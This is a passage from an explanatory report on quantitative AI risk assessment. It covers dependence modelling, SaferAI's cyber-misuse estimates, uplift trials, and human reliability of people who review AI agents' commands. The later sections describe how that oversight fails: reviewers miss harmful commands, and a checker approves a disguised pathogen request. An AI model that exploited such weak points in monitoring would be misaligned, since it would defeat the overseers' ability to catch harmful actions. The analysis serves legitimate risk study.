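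The error grows quickly when more inputs move together. If hostile governments also gave the groups better tools in a crisis, so that 6% of attempts succeeded, the average would be 0.075 and the shortcut would give 0.049, which is 35% too low. In a more extreme case, three small probabilities all rise tenfold in one year out of ten. Each then averages 1.9 times its normal value, and multiplying the averages gives about 6.9 times the normal risk. The correct figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101 times the normal risk, so ignoring dependence underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly 15.

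Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models also assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. They say the problem affects technical inputs as well as human ones. An AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it, so an attacker's chances of success at different steps tend to rise together when a new model comes out.

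### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows lead from each variable to those it influences. Every variable has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the electricity case, one arrow would lead from "crisis" to "attempt" and another from "crisis" to "response fails". The assessor would have to supply six probabilities: one for a crisis, two for an attempt (in calm and crisis years), one for success and two for a failed response. The calculation for a calm year alone needed three. An event tree could do the same calculation if it began with a branch for crisis or calm, but it would repeat all the later branches on both sides.

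An assessor can also use a network to work backwards from effects to causes. Any given year has a 10% chance of being a crisis year, but a blackout picked at random from a long record has a 47% chance of having happened during a crisis. The assessor can use the same procedure to revise the estimates when a new test result or incident report comes in.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a network in which the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend networks for groups of pathways that share some events. They also expect networks to help when assessors disagree, because the probabilities are written down and each person can say which one they dispute and why. This seems especially useful for political variables, where a disagreement about the final number may stem from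 an unstated disagreement about how a particular government would react.

The tables can grow very large. If a variable has *k* others pointing to it and each of those has two possible values, its table has 2ᵏ rows. Three influences require 8 probabilities and ten require 1,024. For a political variable, most of the rows would describe situations that have never occurred, such as an election during a trade war shortly after the release of a powerful model, so experts would have to fill them in with very little evidence.

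A less demanding option is a *copula*, a mathematical function that describes how strongly inputs move together but not why. An assessor can use one when experts agree that attacks and failed responses tend to coincide but disagree about the reason. Because a copula contains no causes, it cannot predict what would happen if the government hired more emergency staff, whereas a Bayesian network can if its arrows are right. Jackson and colleagues also warn that modelling dependence sometimes adds parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

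### Feedback between rivals

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network may not form a loop, which is a major limitation for modelling politics. In an arms race, for example, two countries each build faster because the other does. The natural diagram has a loop, with an arrow from each country to the other, so a standard network cannot show an arms race directly. Jackson and colleagues note this limitation in a Bayesian network that some of them had designed for setting risk thresholds.

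One solution is to give each variable a date. A's decision this year influences B's decision next year, which influences A's decision the year after. All the arrows then lead forward in time, so there is no loop. Suppose that each country either races or holds back every year, depending on what both did the year before. Each country needs four probabilities, one for each combination of last year's choices. With one more per country for the starting year, the model has ten parameters. If the probabilities also change from year to year, a ten-year model needs 74 parameters, two for the first year and eight for each of the other nine. A single variable for "an arms race happens" would need only one probability, but it could not show how the race starts or what might stop it.

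*Agent-based models*, another way to handle feedback, are computer simulations of many actors who follow set rules and respond to one another. The modeller runs the simulation many times and counts how often harm results. In the electricity case, each group could choose its target according to which defences had failed recently, and each network operator could improve its defences after an attack. This again requires more assumptions. The modeller has to specify what each kind of actor notices, wants and does in response, and quite different rules may fit the few known cases equally well.

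The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale between attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots, in which an attack follows a likely path against a fixed defence. But the two sides may adapt to each other within hours during an attack, and their general practices change from month to month. Jackson and colleagues write that adding dates or feedback to a model is technically feasible but substantially increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty. They mention frequently updating a simpler model as an alternative. Experts at their workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

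Some methods can include loops because they do not calculate probabilities. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts describe an organisation as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then look for instructions that would be unsafe. Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a language model. In their example, an automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, the human who could override the decision acts too late, and a malicious user obtains instructions for producing a new pathogen. This kind of analysis can show that the override is too slow, but it does not estimate how often the delay would matter.

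### Where to put politics

An assessor can include politics as a step in the pathway, make a separate estimate for each political situation, or leave politics out of the model and state this as an assumption. The choice depends largely on whether the AI system affects the political situation or only operates within it.

The pathways in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) show how difficult it is to make politics a step. The paper, by Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes six risks by their hazard, event and consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is again a capable model and the event is the release of a harmful agent. Both pathways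 have a place for a capability test at the start and a definite event in the middle.

In the geopolitical pathway, a race to develop AI increases tension between countries, which leads to war. The hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", and the event is listed as "could be triggered by any event". Chin found it harder to separate hazard and event here because the harm is a second-order effect that comes from the competition to build AI, not directly from the use of any system. The historical comparison is the Cold War, when the two superpowers never fought each other directly but their rivalry made local wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense.

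This pathway is useful for explaining a concern. Chin did not intend it for calculation and assigned no probabilities, which would be difficult to add later. If any event can be the trigger, the probability of a trigger is close to 1 every year, and the only real uncertainty is whether the situation escalates. It would be easier to estimate how much more likely war is in a year with an intense AI race than in a year without one. There is also a loop between Chin's pathways, because Chin lists increased international conflict as a consequence of a cyberattack, and conflict makes cyberattacks more likely.

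The alternative is *conditional assessment*, a separate risk estimate for each of several stated political or social situations. In the electricity case, the assessor reports 0.03 blackouts for a calm year and 0.24 for a crisis year. Readers don't have to agree on how likely a crisis is. A reader who puts the probability at *q* can calculate the average as 0.03 + 0.21*q*. If the limit is 0.1 blackouts a year, the average is acceptable as long as *q* is below one third, so a regulator who thinks crises are much rarer than that can approve the system without estimating *q* exactly.

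Separate estimates also let a company adapt its decision to the situation. It could offer the system widely in calm years and restrict access when a crisis begins, because the crisis estimate of 0.24 is well above the limit. This works only if somebody has the authority to declare a crisis and the company can still withdraw access. A company that has published the model for anyone to download can't withdraw access, so the crisis estimate matters from the day of release.

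Conditional assessment also has weaknesses. Real situations do not divide neatly into calm and crisis. Each added two-valued condition doubles the number of estimates, so three conditions require eight estimates. A company may also be tempted to publicise the estimate for calm conditions and leave the estimate for a crisis in an appendix.

It can also miss the AI system's effect on politics. Suppose that releasing the system alarms a rival government and raises the chance of a crisis from 10% to 15%. The estimates for calm and crisis years stay the same, but the average rises from 0.051 to 0.0615. To show this effect, the assessor needs to add a crisis variable to the model and draw an arrow to it from the release. The effect is probably too small to estimate for most individual products, but it is much harder to dismiss for an AI model that a government could use in war, or for an industry's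 products combined.

Leaving politics out is reasonable if it could not change the decision. With a limit of 0.3 blackouts a year, both the calm and the crisis estimates are acceptable, and a sentence stating the assumption is enough. It is less reasonable to leave politics out because a developer can do little about relations between states. The staff in the electricity case respond badly during a crisis, whoever caused it, and a developer who knows this can limit the system's use. Chin's analysis gives some support to the claim that developers have little influence, since most of the remedies for the geopolitical pathway lie in diplomacy, but this concerns who should prevent a crisis rather than whether to assess its effects.

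### Where to stop

A critic could reply that the electricity model already leaves out many variables that might matter, such as the price of stolen passwords, the mood of the staff, the next election and the policies of a neighbouring country. Each of these has causes too, so the list could be extended indefinitely.

Jackson and colleagues concede much of this objection. They find no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, an established catalogue of attack techniques. Biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI have no equivalent catalogue. Every additional scenario adds to the total risk or leaves it unchanged, so a model that omits some scenarios tends to give a lower bound. If that bound exceeds the risk limit, there is good reason to act, but a bound below the limit does not prove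 that the system is safe.

Adding detail to each scenario also means considering more relationships between parameters. With *n* parameters, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might be dependent, so going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Experts at the workshop were sceptical that complex models are worth building with the data now available, because the results may look precise while depending heavily on guesses.

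A shared cause can reduce this burden. If five inputs move together only because of crises, the assessor can link each to a single crisis variable, which takes five links instead of ten between pairs. Ten inputs take ten links instead of 45. This is valid only if the inputs have no other reason to move together once the assessor knows whether there is a crisis.

The better reply to the objection is to let the decision determine the scope. An assessor should keep a variable only if its plausible range could change the decision, and the same test determines whether human factors are worth modelling at all. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that an error in a parameter may matter less if large changes in that parameter barely affect the result.

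The table below applies the test to the electricity case, with a limit of 0.1 blackouts a year. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are invented.

| Input | Plausible range | Average blackouts a year | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 100 to 300 | 0.026 to 0.077 | No |
| Share of crisis years | 5% to 20% | 0.041 to 0.072 | No |
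| Response failure in a crisis | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.045 to 0.057 | No |
| Chance of an attempt in a crisis | 2% to 20% | 0.037 to 0.123 | Yes, above about 15% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% | 0.017 to 0.170 | Yes, above about 6% |

Two of the five inputs deserve further study, one mainly through technical tests and the other mainly through research on attackers. The assessor can fix the other three at reasonable values without studying what causes them. The price of passwords matters only if it could push the success rate above 6%, and a neighbouring country's policies only if they could push the chance of an attempt in a crisis above 15%.

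However, testing one input at a time can miss changes that matter only in combination. With 300 groups and a crisis in 20% of years, the average is 0.108, which exceeds the limit, though neither change does so alone. A more cautious assessor sets all the doubtful inputs to their worst plausible values at once and drops only those that still make no difference. This keeps more variables in the model, especially when the estimate is already close to the limit.

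Assessors also cannot apply the test to a scenario nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having assessors go through a list of capabilities, fields of knowledge, forms of access and areas of possible harm, and consider for each one what the system might do too well and what it might do badly. They accept less detail in exchange for this breadth because "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They give no general rule for when the search is complete, but assessors have to record their reasons for stopping, and others can challenge those reasons.

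An assessor can at least calculate how much the missing scenarios would have to add to reach the limit. In the electricity case, the estimate is 0.051 blackouts a year and the limit is 0.1, so they would have to add 0.049, almost as much as all the scenarios already in the model. Experts can debate whether that is plausible, much as they would debate the size of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If the estimate were 0.095, a single overlooked scenario might push the total over the limit, and the assessor would have little basis for calling the system acceptable.

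## Estimating what people who misuse AI would attempt and achieve

The electricity case used invented numbers for how many groups might attack, how often they would try and how often they would succeed. A real assessor needs to base these estimates on evidence. SaferAI, an organisation that works on methods for managing AI risk, has published a detailed procedure for combining such evidence and applied it to cyberattacks. Other researchers have run trials that directly measure how much AI helps people with little experience.

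### Four inputs

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm from misuse as a product of four inputs:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chance of success is itself a product. If an attack has *n* steps and all of them are necessary, then

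P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each pᵢ is the chance of completing step *i* for attackers who have completed the steps before it.

AI may attract people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack, and it may let existing attackers work faster. Estimating actors and attempts separately makes it possible to distinguish these effects. In the following example, which uses invented figures, AI affects all four inputs.

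| Input | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $38.9 million | 3.9 |

The expected harm almost quadruples even though no single input doubles. An assessor who considered only the chance of success would conclude that AI makes the risk 1.8 times as large.

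### Six steps from a test score to a risk estimate

The procedure of Murray and colleagues has six steps:

1. *Choose the scenarios.* A scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists of each produce 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. The assessor removes unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favours attacks that have happened before. This neglects entirely new kinds of attack, which Murray and colleagues consider tolerable in an estimate for the next 12 months.
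2. *Build a model of each scenario.* The assessor divides the chance of success into steps until an expert could estimate each one. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test. But the model then misses any route to success that nobody wrote down, and experts who estimate different steps may be imagining different attacks.
3. *Estimate the baseline*, the risk without AI. The evidence consists of past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which a specialist then reviews. Murray and colleagues once sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, although it involved only one reviewer.
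4. *Choose indicators.* These are measurable facts about an AI system that may affect the inputs. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies more comprehensive, but benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat on every new model.
5. *Map the indicators onto the inputs.* No formula converts a test score into a number of criminals, so this step relies on *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The experts imagine a model that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimate each input for attackers who have full access to it. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For every estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They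 then discuss their answers and revise them.
6. *Run a simulation.* A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, from which the assessor can read off, for instance, the probability that losses exceed $50 million a year.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) illustrate the fifth step with a small pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, creating and using malicious software, and told them that a criminal group without AI would succeed 25% of the time. The experts raised this to 30–35% for a group with the language models of the time, and to 40–65% for a group whose model could solve the hardest tasks in the benchmark,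 though they disagreed widely.

Once such a mapping exists, a developer can test a new model and look up the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. This estimate is valid only if criminals and their targets still behave as the experts assumed.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the whole procedure to nine scenarios. They examined more than 20 benchmarks and selected Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. In the table below, "2025 AI" means the best scores in October 2025, when leading systems solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

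| Attackers | Attack | Estimated risk with 2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud | Higher (the largest increase) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Theft and sale of passwords | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
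| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| A leading institution with cyber capabilities | Disruption of a regional electricity supplier | Higher |
| A leading institution with cyber capabilities | Disruption of a major electricity supplier | Higher |
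| The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact multiples, and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful.

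They also calculated how much each of the four inputs contributed to the change, using the logarithms of the multipliers because the inputs are multiplied together. In the invented example above, the chance of success accounts for ln 1.8 ÷ ln 3.9, or about 43% of the increase. No input was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, so an assessor has no good reason to study only one. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, and they attributed this partly to attackers' limited infrastructure and the danger of attracting the police. The scenarios also showed no general tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

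The two decreases are surprising, and at least partly an artefact. Nine human experts took part in the study, but they estimated only the scenario of ransomware against a small company. For the others, Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles and asked it for estimates. It sometimes predicted that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. It also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which can reduce an average even when the most likely value rises. For quantities such as the number of actors, the study used a distribution with the mean

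μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where *a* is the smallest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the largest. Suppose that the baseline has 10, 20 and 150 groups, which gives a mean of 40. If a simulated expert answers 15, 22 and 35 for a world with AI, the mean is 23. The expert believes that the typical number of groups has gone up slightly, but the model records a drop of more than 40%.

Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts directly on the small-company scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and by at most 15%, while the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the harm per success at half the human estimates, the expected harm would be an eighth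 as large. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, because SaferAI has not yet compared the models with real incidents. The groups disagreed most about how many people would attack and how often, the inputs that depend most on human decisions. The results for eight of the nine scenarios rest on simulated answers to these questions, so they are weak evidence about attackers' behaviour.

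The study also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This matters more now that developers cite safeguards to justify releasing models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Trials with novices

Uplift trials replace some of this guesswork with measurement, by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers.

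*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory skills that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

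The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, as were most of the differences on individual tasks. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without.

With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before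 they failed, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored, more of them completed the step.

Hong and colleagues estimated a multiplier of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, whereas applying the 1.4 to each task would give almost 3. The multiplier for a typical task is a poor guide to the whole sequence because AI helped with some tasks more than others, and people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next.

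The upper end of the interval matters more for safety than the central estimate. Suppose the acceptable limit is 0.01 successful attacks a year, the risk without AI is 0.004, and AI changes only the chance of success. The risk rises to 0.0057 using the central estimate, which is within the limit, but to 0.0105 using the upper end, which exceeds it. A trial that finds no significant effect can therefore leave open whether the risk is acceptable.

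The result is still a reason not to infer uplift from test scores. Language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but access to them didn't make novices noticeably better at finishing the laboratory work. This is partly because the work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made frequent mistakes on one of the harder tasks, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them.

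The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, though the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The 4.16 and the 1.4 are not strictly comparable, because the first measures accuracy on a computer and the second measures completed laboratory work. Still, an assessor who used the 4.16 to model laboratory work would probably overestimate the uplift by a wide margin.

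*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, on hacking. RAND, a US research institute, ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Participants attempted three complete practice attacks, and AI generally had no significant effect on whether they completed them. On the easiest attack, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When nearly everyone fails, a trial can show whether AI brought people closer to success only if the researchers also record partial progress.

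Both trials used models from 2025. Astra does not need step-by-step human direction, so a trial in which novices did most of the work themselves is a poor guide to what they could achieve with it. As of early October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of newer models had appeared in biology either. The older results still show how far test scores and human performance can diverge, but the size of the gap may have changed.

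### Why motivation is harder to estimate than ability

Researchers can measure ability by giving volunteers a task, such as attacking a practice network. But these volunteers attack because they were asked to, so researchers learn very little about who would attack a real network. Evidence on motivation has to come from what attackers have already done.

The main sources are police cases, government reports, security companies' records and press coverage. Murray and colleagues describe several problems with them. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and can only report attacks they have noticed. Values for the same statistic vary widely between sources, and data more than a year old may no longer reflect current conditions.

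Unrecorded failures make the number of attempts look too low and the success rate too high. Suppose that records show 100 attacks, of which 30 succeeded, but another 400 failed and went unrecorded. The recorded success rate is 30%, but the true rate is 6%. The errors cancel out in the baseline, because 100 × 0.30 and 500 × 0.06 both give 30 successes. They may not cancel out in a forecast, because a success rate of 30% can rise at most 3.3-fold before it reaches 100%, while a rate of 6% could rise almost 17-fold.

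If a kind of attack has never happened, the recorded number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by an estimated increase still gives zero. The assessor has to estimate an absolute number instead, which Murray and colleagues regard as a separate and difficult task. A record without attacks does limit the plausible rate. If there has been no attack of a certain kind in 30 years, and the rate was constant, the assessor can be 95% confident that it was below 0.1 a year (3 ÷ 30). That bound is loose, and it describes the years before attackers had AI.

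Motivation also depends on ability. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If so, this could increase both the success rate and the number of people who try. The trial could not separate the effect of skills from that of motivation, or show whether anyone would have started without an invitation. The models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, which might discourage a casual attacker more than a paid volunteer.

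Better data may come from companies that monitor attacks as they happen. In one of SaferAI's models, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per group rises enough that security companies should be able to detect it. Murray and colleagues propose testing their estimates by comparing them with observed attacks. They warn that it is difficult to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability because AI systems and attack rates are both changing constantly. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online.

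### Attackers who respond to defences

Even perfect records would not be enough to predict what attackers will attempt, because attackers who find one target well defended can choose another. Terrorism researchers made this point long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the department for treating terrorists' decisions much like chance events. It recommended models in which terrorists observe the country's defences and choose accordingly. In the same year, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* that calculating risk by multiplying these three factors can misdirect spending on defence.

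In an invented example, criminals attack either a hospital, where they succeed 50% of the time, or a bank, where they succeed 40% of the time. A successful attack does the same harm at either target. In the past, 90% of attacks were on the hospital. The government can reduce the two success rates by 40 percentage points in total, and has to decide how to divide that reduction between them.

| Defence | Success rate at hospital | Success rate at bank | Overall, if 90% still choose the hospital | Overall, if all attackers choose the weaker target |
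|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Everything on the hospital | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Divided between both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An assessor who treats the 90% as fixed will recommend spending everything on the hospital and predict that successful attacks will fall by almost three quarters. If the attackers switch to the bank, successful attacks will fall by only a fifth. Dividing the money would have halved the success rate whichever target they chose. A model with a fixed number of attempts could instead overestimate the risk, because strong defences at both targets might persuade some criminals to give up altogether.

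Murray and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's models do not represent the tendency of more people to attack when success is more likely. The cyber study also holds defences constant. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, objected that the number of attacks could soar if they became very profitable, and that defenders who were losing a lot of money would invest in protection. He thought asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate, because the experts could take both effects into account.

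GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to that approach. It is a survey about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next. Experts estimated the damage from worms in 2026 with and without wide access to AI that has a certain worm-related capability. The median estimate of total expected damage was tens of billions of dollars with wide access, two to five times as high as without it, although the sample was small.

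SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static, but replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and that experts who each estimate a single total may be picturing different scenarios. An assessor also cannot tell from a single total which input is responsible for the risk. The critic answered that agreement on narrow questions hides the uncertainty about how to combine them. Both arguments have some merit, and the two methods suit different purposes. A direct estimate of the total may be better for deciding whether to release a model, since it can include reactions that nobody knows how to formalise. An assessor deciding which step of an attack to defend needs the separate inputs. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and compare the results, but has not had the time or money to do so.

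One reply to the objection is to model the attackers' choice. In an *attacker-defender model*, the defender moves first, then the attackers see the result and choose whatever best serves their goals. The last column of the table is a very simple model of this kind. It replaces the 90% with an assumption about what attackers want and know, which may also be wrong. Some criminals stick to familiar targets, and others do not notice that a defence has changed. Terrorists may value symbolism or publicity more than damage. The assessor can run the model with several goals and prefer defences that work reasonably well against all of them.

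Another reply is to keep fixed inputs but revise them often. Murray and colleagues expect models of cybercrime to need constant revision and eventual replacement. This works best for frequent attacks. If a country normally has 20 ransomware attacks a month and the number doubles, the assessor will know within weeks, but a doubling in the rate of an attack that normally happens once in 30 years could go unnoticed for decades. Revision can also be slow, as SaferAI took eight weeks to obtain human estimates for a single scenario. Simulated experts are much faster, but they differed most from human experts on the number of attackers and attempts, which are the inputs most likely to change when attackers adapt.

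An assessor who cannot predict which target attackers will choose may still be able to limit the effect of that choice. If all the money is spent on the hospital, the attackers' success rate is at most 0.40, whichever target they choose. If the risk would be acceptable at that rate, the assessor does not need to know which target they prefer. This limit applies only to the targets on the list, and the assessor must still estimate the number of attempts separately.

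## Estimating how operators, overseers and organisations fail

In the electricity case, the network's staff failed to stop a blackout half of the time, which is another invented figure. Past behaviour is a better guide to future behaviour for staff than for attackers, because staff want to prevent the blackout and don't change what they do to defeat a safeguard. Nuclear engineers have also spent half a century estimating how often operators fail, and have compared their predictions with the performance of real crews.

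### From a base rate to an error probability

*Human reliability analysis* covers the engineering methods that estimate how often people fail at a task under given conditions. One standard method is SPAR-H, which analysts at the NRC use for American reactors. Its developers released it in 1995 as a simpler alternative to the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, divide the work into five steps:

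1. Decide whether the task involves *diagnosis*, *action* or both. Diagnosis means all the thinking, from reading the instruments to choosing a response. Action means carrying out the choice, for example by pressing a button. Nearly every task involves both.
2. Rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Any factor that has no clear influence, or about which the analyst knows too little, stays at its normal level.
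3. Multiply the base error rate by the multiplier for each factor.
4. Allow for dependence on earlier errors.
5. Raise the result to a fixed minimum if it is implausibly low.

The base rates are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced the diagnosis rate to the handbook's figure for a control room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose a problem. They traced the action rate to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, where it matches the estimate of how often an operator activates a switch by mistake.

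The multipliers come from more mixed sources. The table shows some of those from the 1995 edition, which had six factors. Later editions split one factor into three and recalibrated some of the values.

| Condition | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| High threat and stress, with adequate time | 5 | Handbook figure for responding to several alarms at once |
| Little experience and poor training | 10 | Handbook figure for novices under stress |
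| Poor written procedures | 5 | Handbook figures for errors in using procedures |
| No written procedures | 10 | Expert judgement; the closest handbook figure is 2 |
| Poor communication and teamwork | 10 | Analogy with poor training and missing procedures |
| Person unfit for duty | 25 | Deliberately cautious judgement, with little evidence |

Suppose that an engineer has to notice and reject a harmful command from an AI agent. The written rules are poor (×5), and an emergency creates stress but leaves adequate time (×5). If both conditions affect diagnosis and action alike, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, and the chance of a slip in the action is 0.001 × 25 = 0.025. The command gets through if either happens:

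0.25 + 0.025 − (0.25 × 0.025) = 0.27

If the engineer is also new and poorly trained (×10), the diagnosis figure becomes 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. For such cases, Whaley and colleagues give a correction. With a base rate *b* and a combined multiplier *M*, the error probability is

*p* = *bM* ÷ (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1)

This multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the result can never exceed 1. Here it gives 0.72.

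Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same influence twice. For example, a complex task takes longer, so an analyst who penalises both complexity and lack of time may exaggerate a single difficulty. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply.

The 0.27 only illustrates the arithmetic and shouldn't be used as an estimate of how well people oversee AI. A reactor crew diagnoses a problem after an alarm, whereas someone who approves an agent's commands all day may have no sign that one of them is different. People are bad at this kind of watching, and Whaley and colleagues note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes. A company could measure its own base rate by putting known harmful commands into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they approve. It would then need multipliers only for conditions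 it could not reproduce, such as a real emergency.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful commands, both will miss the same command 1% of the time only if their failures are independent. To account for dependence, the handbook gives formulas for the chance that the second person fails after the first has failed, where *p* is the second person's normal failure rate.

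| Level of dependence | Formula | Second reviewer fails after the first | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

With high dependence, the second reviewer cuts the number of missed commands by less than half. SPAR-H analysts choose the level of dependence by considering whether the same people do both tasks, how close the tasks are in time and place, and whether new information arrives between them.

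Whaley and colleagues argue that dependence stems from a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next. A checker who knows and trusts the operator, and has no form to fill in, is likely to accept the operator's picture. But two large tasks are usually independent unless the analyst can explain what connects them, and new information can break the connection. By this reasoning, two reviewers who have never met could still be highly dependent if both rely on a summary the AI agent wrote.

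### Predictions compared with reactor crews

The largest test of these methods took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. As NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes, 14 crews of licensed operators each went through four simulated accidents, an easy and a difficult version of each of two types. Thirteen teams of analysts, who did not know the results, predicted how often the crews would fail at particular tasks. The staff who evaluated the crews did not know these predictions.

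| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
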